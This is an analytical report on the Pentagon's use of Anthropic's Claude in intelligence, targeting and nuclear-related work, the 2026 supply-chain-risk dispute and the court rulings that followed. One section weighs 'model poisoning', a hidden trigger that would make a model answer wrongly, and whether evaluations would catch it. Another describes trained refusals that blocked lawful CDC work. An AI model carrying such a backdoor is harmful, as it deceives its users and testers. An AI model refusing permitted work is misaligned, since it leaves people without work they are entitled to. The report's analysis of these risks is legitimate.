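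An adversary could exploit that trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that large AI models are so opaque that manipulation could spread without anyone noticing. It recommends that the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration develop a common method for assessing such risks, including the risk that a model makes things up. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll argues more broadly that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions.

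The work is not necessarily safer without a language model. Human analysts leave out caveats too, and an analyst with only an hour may read just ten of the 40 reports. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, giving leaders more time to confer. A model could also search for evidence against the prevailing view, which busy staff often neglect to do.

Much depends on whether someone has time to check the model's work against its sources. This is routine for a weekly intelligence report but nearly impossible during an attack, when leaders have to rely on what their staffs prepared earlier. The war plans in the president's briefcase are an extreme case, because planners can spend months reviewing them but the president may have less than ten minutes to choose one.

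## What Claude is known to have done in nuclear, missile-defense and related work

The public knows about Claude's military work from court papers, Anthropic's statements, a few named officials and a larger number of unnamed sources. The named sources mostly describe kinds of work, such as intelligence analysis, while details of particular operations come largely from the unnamed sources.

### What Anthropic, officials and the court have put on record

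Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote on February 26 that Claude was "extensively deployed" across the Pentagon and other national security agencies for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, cyber operations "and more". He named no office, weapon or software system. He was writing the day before Hegseth's deadline, when Anthropic had good reason to stress how much the military relied on Claude.

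Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is a little more specific. It describes software engineering for offensive and defensive cyber operations, including the search for vulnerabilities, which Claude can complete autonomously. It also states that Claude, through contractors' products, helped agencies process complex data quickly, spot trends, review documents and make decisions under time pressure. Some of this describes what Claude can do rather than what a particular unit did with it.

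Anthropic has limited knowledge of the details. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see those either. Its list of uses must therefore come from contracts and what partners and customers have told it. If a planner at Strategic Command used Claude to draft a nuclear exercise, Anthropic would probably never learn of it.

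In a March 2 risk memorandum written for another purpose, the Pentagon confirmed some combat-related use of Claude. Michael, who wrote the memorandum, complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" during active operations. He later told the court that an Anthropic executive had made the comment to a supplier of operational support software. Both sides agree that Amodei then told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

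The operation was probably the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's complaint cites a mid-February Fox News report that questions about the raid had led the Pentagon to review its relationship with the company. According to other press reports, Claude contributed to the raid through a Palantir system, which fits Michael's description of the supplier.

Of the three missions on Davies's priority list, as reported by CBS News, cyber warfare is the only one with direct public evidence of Anthropic's involvement. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, and both Amodei and the company's lawyers list cyber work among Claude's uses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a newer model that it first offered for defensive cybersecurity. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reports that the National Security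 Agency, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, was using Mythos by June, and the president's memorandum allowed a waiver for it. The agency began using it after Davies ordered Anthropic's products removed, so this can't have been her reason for listing cyber warfare.

### Claude inside the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's best-documented use of Claude was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting. Maven combines information from many sources on one map. In 2024, it drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

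Most of Maven's work doesn't need a language model. Image-recognition software finds possible targets in drone or satellite pictures and draws a yellow box around each one. The user picks a target and compares the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or weapons that could reach it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

Maven gained language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. It lets staff ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants that draw on their unit's information, and build small tools without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has described language models helping analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses. The models can also look for patterns over time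 in thousands of image detections. According to CSIS, Anthropic's models powered all of Maven's language features up to the time of the dispute.

An unnamed official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. CSIS takes these figures from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and does not explain how the increases were measured.

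Accounts differ on how much Claude mattered to Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on that Maven could work without, because the parts that combine data and assess bomb damage predate large language models. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, the article adds that Claude helped coordinate the other modules and made them easier to operate, but did not directly recommend targets.

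The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, from the first week of the war, relays a Washington Post account in which the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. "The system" there is Maven as a whole, so this account and the one above can both be true. Even a model that only summarizes the intelligence on each candidate target can affect which ones a commander chooses.

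The armed services treated Claude differently. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith said on March 20 that the Marine Corps would not use Claude as part of Maven, citing the department's new guidance. His statement does not establish whether Marines had used Claude before. Maven later moved to other models as part of the removal.

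Claude may also have helped write Maven's code. Michael said in March that Claude "has a good use case on coding", but CSIS found no public confirmation from the government or its contractors that anyone had used Anthropic's coding tool on Maven.

### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The US military hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven and Claude, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The claim that Claude took part comes mainly from unnamed sources. George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) noted that a week into the war, the Pentagon still had not explained exactly how it was using the model.

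Amodei came close to confirming that people in the campaign were using Claude. In his March 5 statement, he wrote about not depriving troops of important tools "in the middle of major combat operations", which would make little sense otherwise. He did not say what they were using it for.

A source who knew Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that its main task was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports. Claude summarized them, identified patterns and found relevant information faster than a human analyst could. This account fits Amodei's list and the way Palantir had connected the model to Maven. It describes a much more limited role than some headlines about AI choosing targets did.

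The same CBS News article quotes Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. He said the military was processing "roughly a thousand potential targets a day" and striking most of them. His figure doesn't measure Claude's output, because he was describing the whole campaign and credited "AI" in general with doing work that used to take days.

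By April 8, the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That averages about 340 a day, which suggests that Montgomery's figure either fits only the first days of the war or includes many candidates that US forces never attacked.

One of the strikes on February 28 hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. The building had once belonged to a neighboring Iranian military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently failed to record that a fence had separated the two for about a decade. Defense One concludes that Maven made it possible to process targets faster than people could check them.

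After the strike, a Pentagon logistics programmer told a local news outlet that the department had built a "Claude-based system" into many core operational decisions. The programmer was describing a general practice and did not connect Claude to the school. The known error was an outdated entry in the underlying database. Claude or a human analyst could have repeated it in a summary, but investigators have not publicly attributed the mistake to either.

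### The nuclear security agency and its laboratories

The work closest to nuclear weapons took place outside the Pentagon, at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its laboratories. They belong to the Energy Department, so Davies's memo doesn't govern them, even though "nuclear weapons" is on her list.

Anthropic's first project with the agency was a safety test. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that in 2024 the two examined whether Claude would give away sensitive nuclear information. According to Anthropic, it was the first leading AI company to evaluate a model with the Energy Department in a Top Secret environment. The test presumably had to be secret because the testers' questions, and their judgment of which answers were dangerous, would have revealed classified knowledge.

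By August 2025 the partnership had produced a classifier, a program that reads conversations with Claude and separates dangerous nuclear questions from legitimate ones, such as those about medicine or research. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs. Anthropic then generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test the program without using customers' real conversations, and the NNSA checked whether the program had classified the prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes these steps.

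According to Anthropic, the classifier caught almost 95 percent of the harmful test exchanges and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported an overall accuracy of 96 percent. The test was small, so the true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. Even 300 harmless exchanges without a mistake would be compatible with a rate of about 1 percent, and the harmless exchanges were only part of the test set. Nuclear questions are rare among Claude's conversations, so at that rate most alarms could be false.

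Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that the classifier is needed. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, Khlaaf argues that a model is limited by its training data, so one trained without nuclear secrets cannot reveal any. This argument is strong for classified facts but weaker for knowledge that someone could piece together from public physics and engineering. The classifier guarded against misuse by Claude's customers and gave no support to US nuclear forces.

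One of the main jobs of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is designing and maintaining nuclear warheads. In July 2025 the laboratory made Claude available to its entire staff of about 10,000, after a pilot program and a one-day event in which some 3,200 of them tried it. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* lists nuclear deterrence among the research areas that would benefit, and says Claude could take in enough material at once to help scientists analyze nuclear simulations.

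This is the closest public evidence comes to showing Claude working on nuclear weapons, but the announcement is promotional and mostly describes what the laboratory could do. More concretely, it lists teams using Claude for emergency response to nuclear and other accidents, fusion energy, manufacturing, biology and supercomputing. No warhead program is on the list. The supercomputing team is perhaps the closest to warhead work, since Claude was helping to develop scientific code, which could include code for warhead simulations. The laboratory used Claude for Enterprise, the commercial version for organizations, rather than Claude Gov.

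Amodei's mention of "modeling and simulation" may partly refer to this laboratory. He was describing the Pentagon "and other national security agencies", and he wrote in the same statement that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to deploy its models at the national laboratories. So the phrase is poor evidence that the Pentagon itself used Claude for nuclear simulations.

Within days of Trump's February 27 post, the NNSA paused the work it was funding that used Anthropic's AI and issued its stop-work orders. Such an order normally suspends a contract while the agency decides whether to resume or end it. On March 6, an agency spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

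The stop-work orders show that Anthropic had active work with the agency, but not that the work concerned warheads. Public descriptions of the relationship suggest it concerned other things. In a summary of its past projects with the Energy Department, written before the dispute, Anthropic named the classifier and the Livermore rollout. The instruction to pause work was also conditional. It applied wherever a team used Claude, so an official could give it without knowing which teams did.

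The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate agency that oversees civilian reactors, refused on February 28 to authorize a Claude model for its staff. The commission has no role in nuclear weapons, so its refusal is irrelevant to the military question.

### Whether Claude ran in a nuclear command or missile-defense system

No public source places Claude in a named nuclear command or missile-defense system. Such systems include the warning satellites and radars, the network that carries launch orders, the C2BMC software that connects missile defenses, and the systems that aim interceptors. Public statements by Anthropic and the Pentagon and press reports on Maven describe Claude's work without naming any of them.

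Several facts could be mistaken for evidence that Claude was used in nuclear or missile-defense work. NBC News reported in February that Anthropic was willing to let the military use its AI for missile defense, and negotiators argued over a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. Both concern what the Pentagon would be allowed to do with Claude, not what it was doing. The Federation of American Scientists has written that AI is already used to maintain the warhead stockpile and in some parts of nuclear command, but it was writing about AI in general, including older image and sensor software.

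Maven could provide a more direct connection. CSIS lists the combatant commands among Maven's users, and Strategic Command is a combatant command, so it is reasonable to suspect that some of its staff had access to Claude through Maven. However, CSIS doesn't name the individual commands, and an intelligence officer at Strategic Command could use Claude to summarize a report without Claude being part of the nuclear command network.

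Kahn gave the clearest account of how the Pentagon had connected Claude, saying that it had no link to anything that could launch a weapon. She also told Scientific American that it sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain places on the classified networks. Users could ask it about information held in the underlying programs, but an officer who wanted to act on Claude's summary would have to use another system.

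Kahn's account is consistent with what CBS News and Defense One reported, and with the technical reasons for keeping a slow and sometimes unpredictable model out of a launch system. But she had left the Pentagon and was speaking about its use of Claude in general. She may not have known about every secret program.

Secrecy also limits what the lack of evidence can prove. The Pentagon would be unlikely to announce that a nuclear planning office used Claude to draft reports, and Anthropic couldn't see that use for itself. A major change to the launch network would be much harder to hide, because it would involve contractors, years of testing and probably Congress. The lack of evidence is therefore fairly good reason to think Claude had no part in the launch network, but little reason to think the same of the staff work around it.

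### What the priority list proves

Davies's instruction to start with nuclear weapons and missile defense is the main reason for thinking that Claude had a role in either. She may have known that it did, since as chief information officer she was well placed to know where the Pentagon had installed the model. Her order to remove Claude from those systems first also seems to imply that it was there, and CBS News wrote of removing Anthropic's AI from "key national security systems", including those for nuclear weapons. Anthropic itself says the government used Claude in cyber warfare, the third mission on CBS's list.

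The other reading is that Davies used a standard ranking of the Pentagon's most important missions, whether or not Claude was used in each. The wording in Alper supports this, since nuclear weapons and missile defense appear after "such as", as examples of critical missions. An earlier list of 17 Pentagon budget priorities, from February 2025 and unrelated to Claude, also included nuclear modernization, homeland missile defense and critical cybersecurity (Breaking Defense, 2025).

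The precedent is suggestive but not conclusive, because a list of 17 items covers a lot of what the Pentagon does. The list also included submarines, munitions and border security, which are not among the reported examples in Davies's memo. A simpler explanation for her choice is that mistakes in nuclear forces, missile defense and cyber warfare could do exceptional harm.

The timing also suggests that the ranking was a standard one. Davies issued the memo about a week after Hegseth announced the ban, which was hardly enough time to find every use of Claude across the armed forces. Contractors were still being asked months later whether they used it. Davies probably knew which networks had Claude, but a network can serve thousands of people working on different missions.

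Davies's list is weak evidence that nuclear or missile-defense staffs used Claude, because she would probably have named those missions anyway. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that these staffs used Claude. If Davies had a 95 percent chance of naming the missions when the staffs used it and an 80 percent chance when they didn't, seeing the missions on her list should raise the reader's estimate to only about 54 percent. Any similar pair of probabilities would also give a small increase.

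Staffs in nuclear forces and missile defense read intelligence, plan operations and write software. The Pentagon was using Claude for all or most of that work elsewhere, so at least a few of these staffs probably used it too. This is better evidence of use in these missions than the priority list. A published exemption for Strategic Command or the Missile Defense Agency would also be much stronger evidence than the list, because only an office that was using Claude would need one.

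## Whether Anthropic's hold over its model endangered these missions

The Pentagon's written case against Anthropic is Emil Michael's memorandum of March 2. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Together with Michael's later statements, the memorandum describes three dangers: officers might need Anthropic's permission at a critical moment, Claude might refuse a lawful task because of its training, or Anthropic might tamper with the model. Any of these could do more damage during a missile attack than during routine office work, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

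### Permission and the missile scenario

According to The Washington Post, Michael asked Anthropic a hypothetical question about whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile launched at the United States. A defense official told the newspaper that Amodei replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. A spokesperson told NBC News that every version of the contract language Anthropic proposed would have allowed this use.

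Michael made a similar claim in a court declaration on March 24. He stated that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the company's restrictions. The passage that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted doesn't mention a missile. Michael was explaining his memorandum's charge that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which is much more than offering to consider exceptions. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operations beyond its usage policy.

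The two sides' accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could have allowed missile defense in its drafts, and Amodei could also have told Michael to call about cases the drafts did not foresee.

It made sense to state in writing that missile defense was allowed, because a strict reader could think Anthropic's general rule against lethal autonomous warfare prohibited it. An automatic interceptor attacks a target with nobody steering it, even if the target is a warhead rather than a person. Nuclear planning is less of a problem. The president decides whether to launch, so a planner who used Claude to compare options would not be operating an autonomous weapon.

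Even if Anthropic had offered no exception, it could not have delayed a defense against an incoming missile. The restriction was contractual, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. An officer who needed Claude could have used it anyway, and any complaint from Anthropic would have come long after the missile's half-hour flight. Claude was also not known to be part of the systems that track and intercept missiles.

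Contract terms can do more harm earlier, when engineers are deciding what to build. A contractor who isn't sure whether a new planning tool counts as part of an autonomous weapon may leave Claude out or wait months for legal advice. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to insist on clear terms or buy from another company, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would interfere with a system already in use.

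### Refusals built into the model

Training can make Claude refuse a task even when the contract allows it. Anthropic adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that it tends to refuse certain requests. This tendency is part of the model the customer receives, and the customer has no simple way to turn it off.

The D.C. Circuit relied heavily on this point. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Some restrictions are specific, such as the one against making nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons. But Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution" with broad principles, such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom, so nobody can list in advance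 everything Claude will refuse.

The restriction on making nuclear weapons would not normally affect Strategic Command or the Missile Defense Agency. Their staffs might ask Claude to summarize intelligence on foreign missiles or draft an exercise, although it could misclassify a harmless request as forbidden. Warhead work at the Energy Department's laboratories is closer to what Anthropic prohibits, and Livermore used the stricter commercial version of Claude. Still, Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over its restrictions.

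The refusals that the government cited most often were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts in 2025. The CDC studies dangerous germs, so its ordinary questions may have looked like those of someone planning a biological attack. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency. Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The incident shows that Claude's training can interrupt lawful government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to avoid this problem.

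Commercial Claude also has separate safeguards that monitor conversations and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the monitor that scores prompts for risk cannot affect the model's behavior, so a refusal on a classified network would have to come from the model's training.

Testing should reveal common refusals but could miss rare ones. To use invented numbers, if Claude Gov wrongly refused one in 10,000 legitimate prompts, a test with 2,000 prompts would have only an 18 percent chance of catching a refusal, while an office that sent 500 prompts a day would see one about every 20 days. A refusal would be a nuisance for an analyst writing a weekly report, but more serious if officers needed an answer within minutes or if Claude were carrying out a long task unsupervised. A nuclear or missile-defense staff would need another way to do the work anyway, because a language model can also fail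 by giving a wrong answer.

Michael's own concern about refusals began with the Maduro raid and the Anthropic executive's question to a contractor. In a podcast interview in March, Michael said he had worried that a safeguard or refusal might stop the software during the next such operation and put troops at risk. He called it a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who realized how much they depended on one supplier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on the appeals court's opinion, Michael also wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

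Michael didn't describe any refusal by Claude or any step by Anthropic to stop its use. Lin noted that the record doesn't show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael's worry about depending on one supplier was reasonable, but the remedy was to install a second model, which the Pentagon had begun arranging by the end of February.

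### Switching off or altering Claude

Michael's memorandum warned of three risks that a missile-warning center could not tolerate. The most serious was that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a battle. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior if it felt the military had crossed its "redlines". The other two were hidden backdoors and "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

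Michael did not explain how Anthropic would do it, and Lin found no explanation in the government's record. Anthropic submitted declarations from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They explained that a deployed Claude model is static, so it does not change or degrade on its own. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model. It also cannot send updates, as a maker of ordinary software could. Changing Claude means training a new model and replacing the old one. Anthropic's only role in a military installation is to provide the model.

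Kaplan and Ramasamy both work for Anthropic, but the government was in a good position to contradict them. The Pentagon and its contractors ran Claude on closed networks, where they could look for any connection back to the company. Michael told the court about an audit checking existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never claimed it had found any intrusions.

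The government soon changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, left out this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". By the time of Lin's August ruling, they were no longer defending the claim that Anthropic could disable a deployed model during a mission.

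The lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might alter a future version before delivering it, which they called "model poisoning". For example, Anthropic could train a new model to give wrong answers whenever a prompt mentioned a certain weapon and to behave normally otherwise. This would work only if the model passed the Pentagon's tests and the Pentagon installed it.

Anthropic could in principle train a new Claude model to have a hidden behavior triggered by uses the company forbids. Before the Pentagon approves a new model, its own testers and outside cloud companies try it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of a baseline model and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. They would probably reveal a model that had become generally worse, but they could miss a hidden behavior if nobody entered a prompt that triggers it. Designing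 such a behavior would be difficult because Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts and would have to guess what a forbidden use looks like.

Any other AI company could poison a model in the same way. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI, meaning models whose inner workings people can't fully inspect. It singled out Anthropic because it did not trust the company, citing its criticism in the press, its insistence on restrictions and its question about the raid. None of this is evidence that Anthropic planned sabotage. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have removed Anthropic's opportunity to sabotage the systems.

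The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version. If it distrusted the next Claude, it could keep using the tested one for a while and look for a replacement. This suits nuclear and missile-defense work fairly well, since the people responsible for these systems already test software carefully before changing it. The risk of a poisoned future version is therefore a reason to be cautious about new deliveries, but not a reason to treat the copies already in use as an emergency.

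### Judge Lin's rulings

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her March 26 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the case "touches on an important public debate" about military AI. That order provisionally blocked the § 3252 designation. She issued her final judgment on August 27, after the government had submitted its full record, which she called "slim".

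Lin found that Anthropic did not fit § 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, which is limited to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in contract negotiations. She wrote that the government's reading would let the secretary apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

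The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures, which the law required him to do. In six identical notices to congressional committees, he asserted that none were available but discussed no alternatives. One obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to use its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from sensitive systems, with Anthropic's help.

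The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization, but Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had changed the rule. Michael completed the memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

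Lin concluded that the security argument was a pretext and that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum was important evidence for this because it described the risk as growing when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and growing further when the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials who really feared sabotage would have been unlikely to seek a deal with Anthropic or discuss using Mythos, but Lin also noted that Michael's email of March 4 called a deal "very close" and that the government later held talks with the company about using Mythos.

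She also found that the government had violated due process by acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond. An earlier hearing might have made a difference, since Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to deployed models.

Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. But she found that the Energy Department's orders to stop using Anthropic's products were unlawful because they carried out a retaliatory directive. The department includes the National Nuclear Security Administration.

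Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to end its dealings with Anthropic by lawful means. She did not decide whether Claude was suitable for nuclear or missile-defense work.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, under § 4713, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. At the May 19 hearing, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These worries apply to any large language model, including the ones that would replace Claude.

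On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority relied on the wording of § 4713, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes their conclusion that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

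On this reading, the Pentagon did not need to prove that Anthropic was planning sabotage or had a remote "kill switch". It was enough that Anthropic trains its restrictions into each new version of Claude. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered the argument about static models by saying that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a fair point about the longer term, because AI models improve quickly and a military that kept its 2025 version of Claude forever would fall behind. But the Pentagon could test the next version or refuse to install it, so the need for updates does not make the 2025 version dangerous.

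The majority also disagreed with Lin on less intrusive measures, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every use of Claude by every major contractor. It found that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting materials on March 19 and had a chance to respond before June 3, when Hegseth refused to reconsider. On free speech, the judges held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for advocating AI regulation.

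Michael's memorandum partly supports both courts' views of the motive, because he complained about both the contract terms and the publicity. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view, since he told Amodei that accepting the terms would avoid the designation, but the insults in Hegseth's post support Lin's. The government also weakened its case by arguing in California that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation just by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

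The two judgments are legally compatible. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. Their own holding concerns the use of Claude in the Pentagon's information systems generally and is not a finding that Claude had endangered a nuclear or missile-defense mission.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson argued that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under § 4713. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly summarizes her dissent as taking the opposite position, as the passages quoted by CCIA show. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". At the May hearing she had already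 called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

Her main practical objection was that the majority's definition covers honest suppliers. A company that openly sells a product with limits and intends to enforce them is certain to "manipulate" it in the majority's sense. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. The objection is strong because every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority's definition seems to leave the secretary largely free to decide which of those refusals make a supplier a security risk.

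On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions and with Lin's judgment.

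Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The rehearing request was still pending when he wrote on November 20, so the § 4713 designation remained in force. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to reinstall Claude.

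## Finding every place where the model is used

To remove Claude, the Pentagon first has to know which systems depend on it. It began asking contractors before it announced a ban. On February 25, two days before Hegseth's deadline, it contacted Boeing and Lockheed Martin about their reliance on Claude. It planned to ask all the "primes", the large companies that supply its aircraft and weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a senior defense official who expected Claude to be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

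Some civilian agencies cut off access first and looked for the consequences afterwards. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude and told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Switching a product off and waiting for complaints finds its users quickly, but it is a bad method for a missile-warning center, where the first person to notice the loss might be an officer in the middle of an alert.

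### Five ways to depend on Claude

Direct use, in which an analyst types a question into a chat window and reads the answer, is the easiest to find because the office has accounts and bills for the service. An administrator can also list everyone who logged in. On a classified network, Claude can run only where someone has installed it, which narrows the search further.

Private accounts are harder to trace. In September 2026 an unnamed US official told Vincent that they paid for Claude and got as much done at home in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official did not say that the work at home was for the government, but if any of it was, a search of the Pentagon's networks would not find it.

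Software can also use Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets it send the model a request and get text back. The software's users may see only a button marked "summarize". Engineers can search the code and network logs for these requests. But if a company gets Claude through a cloud provider, the requests go to the provider, which may offer dozens of other models. The network logs then show only the provider's name, so someone has to check the settings to learn which model handled the request.

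A subcontractor's product may make the same kind of call, and the customer usually can't read its code. Software companies often build on one another's products, so the end user may not know that an application relies on Anthropic, as Breaking Defense points out. In practice the customer has to ask the supplier, which may have to ask its own suppliers.

Code and documents that people wrote with Claude's help don't contain the model. The programs run without Claude, and their code looks like any other code. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that contractors often can't tell whether a given line came from Claude, and can't cleanly remove such code once it is part of a product. Anthropic's coding tool can note Claude's involvement in a project's change history, but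 this helps only if the programmers used the tool and left the notes switched on.

Finally, Anthropic publishes open-source code. The best-known example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, which Anthropic has handed to a nonprofit foundation. The protocol also works with competitors' models, so a program can contain code from Anthropic without using Claude.

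### What the ban covers

Davies ordered the removal of Anthropic's "products". The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote more broadly of "products or services provided by Anthropic" and its affiliates. Both phrases clearly cover a chat account or a program that calls Claude. They fit finished code written with Claude's help poorly, because that code is arguably the programmer's product rather than Anthropic's.

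| Form of dependence | Does the ban cover it in work for the Pentagon? |
|---|---|
| Direct use of Claude as a chat tool | Yes |
| A program that calls Claude | Yes |
| A subcontractor's product that calls Claude | Yes |
| A contractor writing new code or documents with Claude | Probably yes under § 4713; § 3252 alone would allow at least code |
| Code or documents already written with Claude | Unclear |
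| Open-source code published by Anthropic | Unclear |

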